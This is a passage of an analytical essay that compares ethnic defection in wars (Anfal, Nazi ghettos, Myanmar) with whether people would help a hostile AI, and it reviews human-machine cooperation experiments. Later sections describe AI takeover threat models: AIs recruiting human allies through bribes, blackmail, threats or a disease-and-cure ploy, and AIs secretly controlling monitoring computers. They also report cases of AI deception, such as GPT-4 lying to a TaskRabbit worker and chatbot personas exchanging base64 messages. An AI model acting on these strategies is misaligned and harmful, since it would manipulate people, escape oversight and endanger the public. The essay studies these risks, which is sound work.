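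Baghdad's Kurdish battalions, which other Kurds called *jash* (donkey foals), guided troops, helped surround villages and searched the hills for people in hiding. They also persuaded villagers to give themselves up by promising an amnesty, and many of those who accepted it disappeared. A Kurd speaking Kurdish, perhaps from a tribe the villagers knew, could make that promise more believable than an Arab officer could.

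Some of the militiamen may have believed the promise. The government had been clearing Kurdish villages for years and had usually moved the people to guarded settlements, so in the spring of 1988 a militiaman could reasonably have expected it to do so again. By late summer, thousands of men had vanished and none had written home. The promise would then have been much harder to believe, and a militiaman who still brought villagers in could have known it was false.

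The government relied on greed as well as lies. In June 1987 Ali Hassan al-Majid, the official who would direct the Anfal, ordered the execution of captives aged 15 to 70 from prohibited areas once they had given any useful information. The order also let the Kurdish commanders and their fighters keep what they seized, except the heavier weapons. A fighter who took a villager's sheep could not easily claim that he had only followed orders, though he might still not have known what had happened to the villager.

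Refusing was dangerous because a militiaman who deserted lost his exemption from the army and could be executed. His own village was not safe either. In a recorded speech, al-Majid described telling Kurdish commanders that he could not spare their villages because he was going to attack them with chemical weapons. By 1988, the government was demanding far worse things of men who had joined to avoid the Iranian front than they had originally agreed to do.

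Survivors told Human Rights Watch that some militiamen let people slip through the army's lines, hid them or got them into towns. Some did it for relatives, and some took money. These cases suggest that being Kurdish did restrain part of the force, because the men risked punishment by the government. But they helped mostly in secret, and they did not stop the campaign by refusing as a group to take part.

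Kurds also got help from outside their ethnic group. Taimour Abdullah Ahmad, a boy of about twelve, survived a mass shooting in the southern desert in which his mother and sisters died. He crawled out of the pit with gunshot wounds, and an Arab Bedouin family hid him. They did not share his language, and they could have been killed for hiding him.

The militiamen behaved differently once the danger to them changed. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, Kurdish parties offered the *jash* an amnesty, and many of them joined the uprising against Baghdad. Their ethnicity was the same as in 1988, but the government now looked weak and the Kurdish parties were willing to take them back.

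### Jews under Nazi rule

The Nazis meant to kill every Jew they could reach, so no Jew could permanently save himself by helping them. But they could still offer a few more weeks of life, or pretend to offer more.

In *Ordinary Jews* (2017), the political scientist Evgeny Finkel compares how Jews behaved in the ghettos of Minsk, Kraków and Białystok, and distinguishes collaboration from cooperation. Collaborators knowingly harmed other Jews for their own benefit, for instance by informing on people in hiding. Those who cooperated dealt openly with the Germans because they hoped to save at least part of the community. They included many members of the Jewish councils, which the Germans set up to run the ghettos. A council that sent workers to German factories might be helping Germany's war effort, but its leaders often thought the Germans would spare a useful ghetto.

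Most Jews did neither. They tried to cope by finding food and staying together, or they hid, escaped or resisted. Finkel traces much of the difference between cities to life before the war. In Minsk, two decades of Soviet rule had mixed Jews with non-Jews at school and at work. More Jews there had non-Jewish friends who might hide them, and the Jewish underground worked closely with the non-Jewish one. Jews with friends outside the ghetto had an alternative to obeying the Germans, which others lacked.

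Minsk's council leaders also used their positions against the Germans. Ilya Mushkin, the first chairman, secretly helped the underground until the Germans executed him. In July 1942 the Germans ordered his successor, Moshe Yaffe, to calm a crowd of Jews they had gathered. When gas vans arrived, Yaffe shouted to the crowd to run, and the Germans killed him.

The ghetto police are the hardest group to judge. In Warsaw, about 2,000 Jewish policemen served in a ghetto of nearly 400,000 people. Many had joined to feed their families or escape forced labour, before the deportations began. In July 1942 the Germans started sending the ghetto's inhabitants to the Treblinka death camp, telling them they were being resettled. The policemen helped force people to the trains. Adam Czerniaków, the head of the Warsaw council, killed himself on the second day of the deportations.

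At first, policemen could have believed that the deportees were being resettled. As news of Treblinka reached the ghetto, the Germans relied more on threats. In late August they ordered each policeman to deliver five people a day or lose his own family. Some policemen quit or hid. Others handed over strangers to save their wives. In September the Germans sent most of the policemen and their families to Treblinka as well.

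A policeman who met his quota still cared about other Jews, but he cared more about his family, as Khambiyev did when he surrendered in Chechnya.

Some people kept helping the Germans even when the Germans had less to threaten them with. In Berlin, the Gestapo tortured Stella Goldschlag, a young Jewish woman, and promised to spare her parents if she found Jews in hiding. She kept working for the Gestapo even after the Germans sent her parents to Auschwitz in 1944, where they died. She was still at the Gestapo's mercy, so her choice was not free even then.

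Jews also punished collaborators among themselves under these conditions. In October 1942 the Warsaw underground assassinated Jakub Lejkin, who had commanded the Jewish police during the deportations and helped carry them out. A group with almost no power could still make collaboration dangerous, but the assassination came too late to protect most of the ghetto's residents, whom the Germans had already deported.

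### Rohingya conscripts in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of Rakhine State and into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators said the army's senior generals should be prosecuted for genocide. In 2024 the same army was recruiting Rohingya men as soldiers.

By early 2024 Myanmar's military was losing Rakhine State to the Arakan Army, a force drawn mainly from the state's Buddhist Rakhine majority. In February the military announced it would enforce a conscription law that applied to citizens. Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, but the military conscripted Rohingya anyway. Human Rights Watch reported in April that the military had abducted and forcibly recruited more than 1,000 Rohingya men and boys since February. Soldiers seized some in night raids and threatened the families of others. The military sent many to the front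 after about two weeks' training.

The army also lied to some recruits about the reward, promising them citizenship cards that they generally did not get. Some Kurdish militiamen may have been deceived about whom they were serving, but these recruits already knew what the army had done to their people. Threats are enough to explain why most of them served.

Others seem to have had more choice. Rohingya armed groups, including one that had attacked police posts before the army's 2017 campaign, fought on the army's side against the Arakan Army. They recruited refugees in Bangladesh, many of them by force. Their leaders could see both sides as enemies of the Rohingya but the Arakan Army as the more immediate danger, because it was taking over the places where Rohingya lived and its fighters also abused Rohingya civilians.

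Few of these men are ethnic defectors in Kalyvas's sense. They served an army opposed to their group's aims, but they mostly fought Rakhine rather than other Rohingya. This made them easier for the army to use, because a man who would refuse to burn a Rohingya village might agree to burn a Rakhine one, particularly if he thought the Rakhine would burn his own village.

In Buthidaung township in the spring of 2024, Rohingya recruits helped Myanmar's army burn Rakhine homes, and Rohingya civilians suffered for it when Arakan Army fighters later burned Rohingya homes. A person can therefore do great harm to his own group without turning against it, if the group's enemy sends him to fight somebody else.

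### What the boundary deters

Shared ethnicity seems to hold people back most when they would be openly and knowingly harming members of their own group. In the Afghan surveys, even people whom the insurgents had hurt rarely wanted to help the other side. During the Anfal and the Holocaust, some people serving the killers still took serious risks to save victims. The rescues are surprising given the Kampala games, in which players showed no special affection for coethnics when nobody could see them. Either affection grows when lives are at stake, or the rescuers acted on ties to family, friends and neighbours that strangers in a laboratory don't have.

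Shared ethnicity does much less to prevent acts whose harm is hidden or indirect. A man may hand over a name, guard a road or fight a third group without feeling that he has turned on his people. Recruiters can exploit this by asking for something small or hiding the purpose. They can also send a coethnic to ask, because people who are reluctant to deal with outsiders are more willing to trust one of their own.

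People differ in what holds them back. In Kampala, the selfish players were the ones who treated coethnics better when others could see them. In a war, the people most tempted to defect for money may also be the most deterred by the threat of punishment. Once the government protects them, little else may stop them. Someone who would refuse even in secret is less likely to defect when the army arrives, though a threat to his children may still make him do it.

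In-group policing also depends on the group's ability to punish defectors. It works where people live close together, expect to stay, and think their side may win. It is much weaker when enemy troops are stationed nearby or the enemy has already taken a person's neighbours away. Only conscience and private loyalties then restrain that person, and the enemy may be holding the people they are most loyal to.

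## Do people side with humans over machines?

Loyalty to humanity might keep people from siding with an AI even when nobody can punish them for it, as conscience and private loyalties restrain people in war. Researchers have looked for signs of this loyalty by varying whether people play a game with humans or machines.

### Robot teammates and human opponents

A Kurdish militiaman belonged to a tribe as well as an ethnic group, and his choice of side depended partly on which mattered more to him. Fraune, Sabanovic and Smith (2017) set up a mild version of this conflict in *Teammates first*, with robots on a player's own team and humans on the other. They reported that people favoured their robot teammates over their human opponents.

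*Ties That Bind* (Collins, Fraune and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up to compare Japan with the United States. Two students and two robots, grouped at random, played a digital game against another team of students and robots. Players also decided how to divide blasts of loud noise among the humans and robots. A player who gives more noise to a human opponent than to a robot teammate is favouring the robot, even though only the human is likely to find the noise unpleasant.

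In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) found that players favoured teammates over opponents and humans over robots, but the team mattered more. As an invented example, suppose a player treats someone 3 points better for being on his team and 1 point better for being human. A robot teammate then gets 3 points and a human opponent gets 1. Another 102 people, who played on teams where humans were the minority, half or the majority, also showed both preferences.

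People prefer humans, but even being assigned to a team at random can outweigh that preference. This is weak evidence about whether people would betray humanity, because in the Japanese version both teams included humans and robots. A player who favoured his robot teammate was also helping his human one, and could see the contest as one between two groups of people who each had some machines.

### A machine with a familiar face

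Culture is closer to ethnicity than a temporary team is. De Melo, Terada and Santos (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, tested whether a shared culture reduces people's bias against machines. They recruited 945 people online, about half in the United States and half in Japan, to play 20 rounds of the prisoners' dilemma. The researchers told each player that their partner was either another participant or an autonomous machine, but everyone actually played against a computer script that followed the same rule in both cases.

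Each player's partner was shown as a face typical of one of the two countries. When the face looked foreign, players cooperated in 41 percent of rounds with a supposed human and 34 percent with a supposed machine. When the face looked like someone from their own culture, they cooperated about equally with both. The researchers concluded that a shared culture can offset the bias against machines.

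That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The 7-point gap was barely statistically significant and explained about 1 percent of the variation in behaviour. The researchers also analysed the foreign and same-culture pairings separately, which doesn't directly test whether the bias was smaller in one than in the other.

Players cooperated with partners from their own culture in about 37 percent of rounds, whether they thought the partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated slightly more often with humans from another culture, in 41 percent of rounds. A shared culture therefore did not make people prefer a machine to a human, although a shared team did in Fraune's experiments. The researchers suspect that some players were especially generous to foreign humans to avoid seeming prejudiced, and saw no need to do the same for foreign machines.

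The partner's facial expressions affected cooperation more than whether the partner was human. Cooperative faces showed joy when both sides cooperated and regret after exploiting the player, while competitive faces showed the opposite. With foreign partners, people cooperated in 45 percent of rounds when the face was cooperative and 29 percent when it was competitive. When it was cooperative, they didn't clearly treat humans better than machines.

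### Cheating a cooperative machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, but took advantage of the AI more. This suggests that expecting machines to be selfish is not why people cooperate less with them.

In one trust game, 403 people played as either the first or the second player, with a human or an AI as partner. The first player could end the game at once with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two US cents, so taking the 100 points earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

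Three-quarters of second players shared with a human, but only a third shared with an AI. Yet they were at least as likely to expect cooperation from an AI (83 percent) as from a human (79 percent). The researchers compared this result with those from three other games.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Could a player gain by cheating a cooperative partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
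| Trust, first player | 74 percent | 78 percent | No |
| Trust, second player | 75 percent | 34 percent | Yes |
| Prisoners' dilemma | 49 percent | 36 percent | Yes |
| Chicken | 69 percent | 56 percent | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 86 percent | 80 percent, a gap that could be chance | No |

People treated the AI clearly worse only where they gained from it. The stag hunt helps rule out the explanation that people just want to beat machines. In that game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner got 50 points instead of 100 but left the partner with nothing. Someone who cared mainly about beating the AI should have defected, and few people did. People also reported feeling guilty after exploiting a human but not after exploiting an AI.

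A player who kept all 100 points did so because taking money from an AI did not bother him. He was not protecting any human from the AI, so these results don't show loyalty to humanity. The same player might accept an AI's money to harm strangers if the pay was good and he could avoid thinking about them.

But an AI that recruited such a man could not rely on his gratitude. He would probably cheat it when he could, so it would have to pay him only after he had done the work, or have leverage over him, as the Kadyrovtsy had over their recruits.

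### Partners that can hold a conversation

All these experiments on culture and cheating came before chatbots that can discuss a plan with their partner. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoners' dilemmas, some against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and some against each other. Each match had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, so players never knew which round would be the last, and cheating could always hurt them later.

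Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. When they could chat with it before the match, they cooperated in 84 percent. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 percent. Among people who chatted before every round, those paired with another human cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those paired with the AI. That gap was borderline statistically significant and was no longer clear in the last three of the seven matches.

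Players also seemed less guarded with the AI. Their most common strategy with human partners was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move), while with the AI it was to cooperate whatever the partner did. But the two strategies look the same when the partner never defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human was almost always responsible. Players may have trusted the AI more than they trust other people, or they may have had no reason to retaliate.

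Other recent experiments found a bias against AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite three from 2025, led by Fabian Dvorak, Christoph Engel and Alicia von Schenk, in which people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played against partners described as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The description affected most measures of cooperation, but a sample of 30 is too small to show by how much.

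Chat may explain why Anwar and Georgalos found no bias. But they had no group of humans playing each other without chat, so they can't show that their players had a bias to begin with, or that chat removed it. If chat does remove the bias, the older experiments understate how willingly people would work with a current AI.

### Does the thought of machines unite people?

People might not think of humanity as a group until they see something outside it. Psychologists call a wide identity that contains narrower ones a superordinate identity. They have found that people often become less prejudiced when they think of themselves and an outsider as sharing one.

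*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six tests of whether thinking about robots reduces prejudice, with 3,312 people in total. In one study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking over human jobs or that this was mostly a myth. The researchers then asked which of four groups, such as immigrants or people of another race, they would refuse to live near. Those who read that robots were taking over named 0.38 groups on average, compared with 0.59 for the others.

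In another study, 729 people handed out bonuses averaging $100 to workers in an imaginary community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29, which could have been due to chance.

The effects are small, and some of them may have little to do with identity. In a study of 599 people, half rated how they would feel about immigrants and other groups as doctors, politicians or in-laws. The other half rated the same groups and also a humanoid robot, and they rated the human groups nearly 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. But people who have just imagined a robot as an in-law may rate an immigrant higher by comparison, without feeling any closer to humanity.

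The last two studies measured identification with humanity directly. In one, 583 people wrote a short essay, some about the growing robot workforce and the rest about breakfast or a time they had felt anxious. Writing about robots led people to identify with more human groups but did not reduce prejudice overall. In the other, 607 people read a short text, and those who read about robots identified more with humanity and rated other groups about 5 points higher. So there is better evidence that robots make people identify more with humanity than that this changes how people treat one another.

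But Jackson and colleagues also report that, among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years became more prejudiced, partly because unemployment rose. Reading about robots for five minutes may make a person feel closer to the rest of humanity, but he may still blame immigrants when he loses his job.

Research on job loss suggests another reason to doubt that machines will unite people. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people rated being replaced by a robot as less threatening to their identity than being replaced by another human. People seem to compare themselves mainly with other people, so losing a job to a person can hurt their pride more than losing it to a machine.

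Some people do identify strongly with humanity without any prompting. The psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues measure this with a nine-item questionnaire about how much people identify with their community, their nation and people all over the world. Their article *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* reports that such identification is more than an absence of prejudice. It also cites studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust, which found that the quality rescuers most often shared was a sense of belonging to one human family.

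If the rescuers described themselves accurately, attachment to humanity can lead people to risk their lives for strangers. But they gave these accounts long after the war, when they were widely admired, so the accounts are weaker evidence of their motives.

The questionnaire measures attachment to people and has no questions about machines. Someone who cares about strangers whatever their race or religion might refuse to harm them on an AI's behalf, but might also be among the first to sympathise with an AI that seemed to be suffering.

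### What the games leave out

The stakes in these games were small. Players in the experiment on culture earned tickets for a $30 lottery, and the second player in the trust game could gain 60 cents by cheating. The machines had no hostile aims that the players knew of, and nobody threatened a player's family.

Another limitation is that in most of these games, players decided only how to treat the machine, and their choices affected nobody else. Siding with a hostile AI would mean helping it against other people. How someone treats a machine in a game may therefore not predict whether they would side with an AI.

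Higher stakes could make people more loyal or less. Loyalty may have grown with the danger during the Anfal and the Holocaust. Similarly, a player who doesn't care whether a human or a robot hears a loud noise may care a lot whether humans survive. But a hostile AI could offer far more than 60 cents, or threaten people the player loves.

A better experiment would offer people money to help a partner take earnings from strangers. The researchers would tell some participants that the partner was an AI acting for itself, and others that it was a human from either their own ethnic group or a rival one. If shared humanity matters, fewer people should help the AI than the human rival. Half the participants could choose in secret and half in front of others, which would help separate conscience from fear of disapproval. The sums would be small and there would be no real danger, but helping the AI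 would at least mean harming other people.

### People who act for chatbots

Some people have already spent months working on behalf of a chatbot. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for the September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Starting around April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being. Most had been using ChatGPT's GPT-4o model.

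These users often began posting on behalf of the new persona. They published its manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and spread "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some relayed messages between two chatbots. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding most people can't read unaided, and the users presumably kept relaying messages they didn't understand. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who joked that people were being used as "copy and paste bots".

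Users also put pressure on OpenAI after it retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many of these users grieved as if a friend or lover had died. They campaigned to get the model back, and OpenAI restored it within days. Lopez suspects that the campaign's success was more than luck for the model, and warns that future models will know the tactic works. But the users' attachment is enough to explain the campaign, even if the model had no plan to make them fight for it.

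Lopez sought out accounts like these, so the essay can't show how common they are. Lopez links the behaviour to heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but also describes cases among successful software developers and people who had once sneered at AI. CivAI says about 30 percent of cases led to a project such as spreading seeds. That figure covers only people already dealing with such a persona, and they may be very rare among chatbot users.

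Rare behaviour can still involve many people when a product is popular. Lopez uses a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users. If one in 100,000 of them had such a persona, there would be 1,900 cases, and 30 percent of those, or 570 people, would be working on projects. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, but the example shows how an AI could find hundreds of helpers even if nearly everyone ignored it.

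A commenter on Lopez's essay argued that these users were misguided altruists, since anyone who believed a conscious being was in trouble would naturally try to help it. Lopez agreed that many acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. Either way, few users seem to have thought they were betraying humanity. Like the Kikuyu loyalist who thought he was bringing independence closer, they could see their actions as good for everyone. Lopez also thinks most of the personas were probably not malicious, so the users were not knowingly helping a hostile AI.

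Other people have helped an AI for pay without knowing that it was one. In a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Nobody knows whether the worker would have refused if GPT-4 had told the truth. The question may have been a joke, and someone who needs the money might well solve a puzzle for a robot.

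## Would shared humanity stop people from helping a hostile AI?

The Reddit users who spread manifestos for their chatbots mostly thought they were doing good. A person who knowingly helped a misaligned AI against other people would be closer to an ethnic defector. No AI is known to have recruited people for such a fight, so arguments about whether this could happen draw partly on experiments and mostly on comparisons with human wars.

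### Why an AI would want human allies

An AI runs on computers that people can switch off. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers how AIs might get around this. He supposes that a very large number of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with one another. They would need servers and buildings that nobody could shut down. Human allies could rent or buy these for them, and the authorities would find the property hard to spot because it would officially belong to people.

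Karnofsky thinks AIs might recruit these allies by manipulation, deception or blackmail, or by sincerely promising to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. Help from people who were deceived isn't evidence about their loyalty, because they haven't knowingly chosen a side. For example, a landlord might rent to an AI thinking that his tenant is an ordinary company.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied AI takeover. Shulman thinks an AI could steal money and hire people online, including criminals, without telling them who they were working for. It could also approach governments, and a country behind in AI might provide land, workers and server farms in exchange for the technology to catch up. He mentions North Korea, Russia and China as possible trading partners.

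Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, including that another country would take the deal if this one refused. He said it could also threaten to kill individual leaders. He didn't think persuasion alone would be decisive, since people resist it, but he thought it could be when combined with bribes and threats.

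Shulman also describes a takeover in which the AI needs no human allies. If AIs secretly controlled the computers that people use to monitor them, governments might build robot factories and automated armies while believing that everything was going well. People's loyalties wouldn't matter, because they wouldn't know there was a side to choose. Human allies matter more if an AI acts early, perhaps because it expects a newer AI to replace it.

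Even then, a small faction of human allies might be enough if the AI could give them an advantage like the one American forces had in the Iraq wars. Shulman recalls that those forces destroyed about a hundred enemy tanks and planes for each one they lost, largely because their weapons were better aimed.

### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, who made up roughly 99 percent of his army. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts how AI will develop, uses this conquest and two others in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) to argue that a small AI might take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

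In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He suggests that the war might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. By the time the side with advisers won, the advisers might be giving the orders.

Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that a few cases can't prove anything about AI. One reader objected that the Spanish won mainly because of smallpox and other European diseases, rather than technology or strategy. Kokotajlo conceded for a while that such conquests might require chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He also notes that plague played no part in the success of Afonso, the Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean. The objection doesn't affect the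 point about allies much, because smallpox killed people on all sides and can't by itself explain why so many warriors fought beside Cortés instead of against him.

A more serious problem is that these warriors may not have been disloyal to anyone. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, were rivals of the Aztecs. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the native population consisted of mutually hostile peoples looking for help against their strongest neighbour. They had no reason to feel that they and the Aztecs belonged to one group just because neither came from Europe.

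The conquest therefore shows how much an outsider can gain when no wider loyalty exists, but not whether an outsider can overcome one. Ethnic defection is better evidence that such a loyalty can be overcome, since the Kurds and Chechens who changed sides did recognise a common identity with the people they fought. Shared humanity may fall between these two cases. People everywhere know that they are human, and in experiments by Jackson and colleagues, reading about robots made some people identify more with humanity. But few people have ever had to act on that identity in a war.

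### Helping for gain and helping on principle

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity. In September 2025, he argued to Patel that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He includes technologically enhanced humans among the possible successors.

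Each step could be true without the result being good, and Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be bad. He still encourages people to see succession as an achievement. He told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified. According to *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article in Truthdig, Sutton has said that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession.

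That doesn't mean Sutton would help a hostile AI. In the same interview with Patel, he said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which rules out a violent takeover. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he objects to centralised control based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation, among AIs as among people. A misaligned AI might still benefit from such views, because a person who opposes restraining AIs in general could help one escape without knowing what it intended.

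Sutton is not alone. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argues that restraining digital minds would be wrong. According to the essay, few people hold this position, but some of them are influential. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on how to create a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. A former member of Congress told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. The organiser, Dan Faggella, called him brave and said he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

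Faggella was probably right about the rest of the country. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults surveyed that autumn wanted strong regulation of AI. However, the institute campaigns for such regulation, and wanting it doesn't prove loyalty, since someone who favours strict laws on AI could still take an AI's money when their rent is due.

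People who would help a hostile AI on principle call for different precautions from people who would help it for gain. Humans can offer a mercenary more than the AI does or threaten him with prison. Neither would work well on a believer, who might help for nothing and accept the punishment. But a believer wants the AI to be a worthy successor to humanity, and might turn against it if he learned that its goals were pointless or cruel. A mercenary may not care about its goals as long as he expects to survive and get paid.

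A single believer with access to the computers an AI runs on could also help it more than a hundred hired people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a reason to expect that some people with that access will be believers. It argues that people who build AI while fearing its consequences feel a strong conflict, which makes them receptive to ideas in which they are heroes and the future will be good. Wanting AI to succeed humanity is one of the less common ways to resolve that conflict. The theory is plausible, but it is about why the idea might spread, not how many people in AI companies hold it.

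### Which causes of ethnic defection could arise with an AI?

An AI could probably offer money. People already do paid jobs for AIs without knowing it, as the TaskRabbit worker did, and Shulman notes that North Korea's government raises revenue by stealing cryptocurrency. Governments needed organisations to find, vet and pay their defectors, and weak governments couldn't manage this. Many copies of an AI could do much of this work through messages and bank transfers. We don't yet know whether an AI in hiding could run such an organisation for months without being caught.

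An AI would find it harder to protect its recruits, because early in a conflict human governments would control every place where a recruit could live. By Kalyvas's reasoning, the recruit would be in the same position as a villager who wants to join the army while the rebels still hold his village. An AI would therefore probably find few open supporters until it controlled territory or had a government on its side.

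Secret supporters need less protection. In Afghanistan, men in Taliban-controlled villages were as likely as men in other villages to say they would phone in a tip, perhaps because the call was anonymous. Someone who copies a file for an AI might feel equally safe. And if a government had made a deal with the AI, an engineer who built the AI's servers would be obeying his own country's laws and would need protection only from foreigners.

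Shulman also imagines an AI releasing a deadly disease and giving the cure only to people who surrendered. Joining the AI would then protect people from its own attack, much as joining Kadyrov protected former rebels from the Russian army. The Chechen case is well documented, but the disease is a thought experiment that depends on abilities no AI is known to have.

Rivalry among humans already exists, so an AI would not have to create it. Karuna's men began working for the Sri Lankan army when the Tigers were hunting them, and a country losing a war to another might turn to an AI out of similar desperation. Its people would probably think they were defending their homes, not attacking humanity. The Rohingya conscripts fought the Rakhine for an army that had expelled their own people, and an AI could similarly ask its allies to fight only those they already hated.

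Some people might also fear a human dictator more than an AI. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that a successful AI takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values, and that there are reasons to think human coups could be especially bad. A person could accept this argument and still refuse to help either side. But someone who was sure that somebody would seize power, and thought the only candidates were the AI and a brutal general, could use the argument to justify helping the AI.

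Revenge is less likely to work in an AI's favour. The ethnic wars show that people will join a side to get revenge, and many people have been hurt by other humans. But a man whose brother died in an air raid usually blames the air force or the country that sent it, so he would join an AI only if it offered to strike back at them. The AI would also make enemies by killing people. Pashtun villagers turned against the foreign army after it harmed them, but mostly forgave the Taliban for similar harm. If people treat AIs as foreigners, they may hold an AI's killings against it and forgive killings by their own government.

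An AI could also give people moral reasons to help it. Shulman suggests it could argue that it never agreed to human rule and did not elect the officials in charge. It could add that it has nothing against keeping humans alive. There is some direct evidence that people can be moved to act on an AI's behalf, because chatbot users have campaigned for AI rights and for the return of a model they loved. But those campaigns required little of them and didn't require anyone to get hurt. The claim that such reasons could lead people to harm others rests on the analogy with human conflicts, in which Kikuyu loyalists and others fought their own people and said it was for their people's good.

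### Could the human line be harder to cross?

A person's ethnicity is often debatable. Scholars disagree over whether the Embu were Kikuyu, and Iraqi officials registered Yazidis as Arabs or Kurds depending on what suited them. An Embu guard could feel that he had joined his own kind by thinking of himself only as Embu. Someone who defected to an AI could not reclassify himself as an AI, so if he wanted to feel the same way, he would have to find another way to do it.

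Someone who helped an AI also couldn't assimilate into its side. A Kurd who served Baghdad could move there and raise his children as Arabs, and in a generation nobody would remember which side the family had come from. The AI's helper and his children would still be human, so if the AI came to treat humans badly, they couldn't escape by passing as members of the winning side.

Shared humanity can't stop someone from helping an AI if he doesn't know it is an AI. Patel suggested that an AI might deceive a government by posing as a criminal gang in need of a server farm. More generally, an AI can pass for a human over text or voice, where people lack the unmistakable evidence they would have in person.

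Assimilation also matters less than it seems to. Most of the Kadyrovtsy never tried to become Russians. They wanted safety, wages or revenge, and could get these while remaining Chechen. A human could help an AI for the same reasons.

The danger that the AI would kill its helpers along with everyone else should deter people most. Kaufmann's prediction that people stay on their own side is most convincing in this situation. Governments in ethnic wars usually want to rule the rebels' people, so a defector can reasonably expect a place in society after the war, but an AI with enough robots might not need any humans.

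Even a threat to everyone might not stop people from helping a hostile AI. Some members of the Warsaw ghetto police handed over other Jews after they knew about Treblinka, to keep their own families alive for a few more weeks. They had very little choice, unlike a rich man offered a job by an AI. But people may also not believe that they are helping to destroy everyone. Some Kurdish militiamen may not have realised in the spring of 1988 what the Anfal would become, and an AI's helpers would have no earlier AI takeover to learn from.

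### Could it be easier to cross?

Ethnic groups often punish defectors, as the Tigers did, and the Kampala games suggest that some of what looks like loyalty is fear of such punishment.

No organisation polices humanity in this way. Sutton's first step, that nothing gives humanity a unified point of view, also means that nobody speaks for humanity as the Tigers claimed to speak for Tamils. Governments can punish people who help a dangerous AI, and they have far more power than any rebel group, but they punish people for breaking national laws. If one government decided to work with an AI, its citizens would risk punishment for refusing to help, and no higher authority could protect them.

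Humanity is also rarely anyone's first loyalty. Khambiyev gave up the Chechen cause to save his relatives, and someone in his position seems unlikely to hold out longer for strangers on other continents. The people who risked their lives to rescue Jews during the Holocaust suggest that a few would. But most people's choice would probably depend on whether their family, country or religion was also on the human side. If the AI threatened all of these at once, they would reinforce loyalty to humanity, so an AI that wanted allies would have good reason to avoid doing that.

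An AI could also deal with each person separately. Kadyrov could negotiate with only a limited number of commanders, mostly men he knew. Using deliberately simplified assumptions, Karnofsky estimates that the company that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal in number to about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If even a small fraction of those copies worked on recruitment, each could study one person's debts, quarrels and beliefs for months and then make that person a secret offer.

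People who receive private offers can't easily act together. Villagers who see a neighbour in uniform can shun him, which may deter others from joining. If every offer is secret, each person has to decide alone, without knowing whether others are refusing. But a recruiter that makes millions of secret offers is likely to contact many people who will report it, so an AI would have to choose its targets carefully. People can also set traps for it by pretending to be interested.

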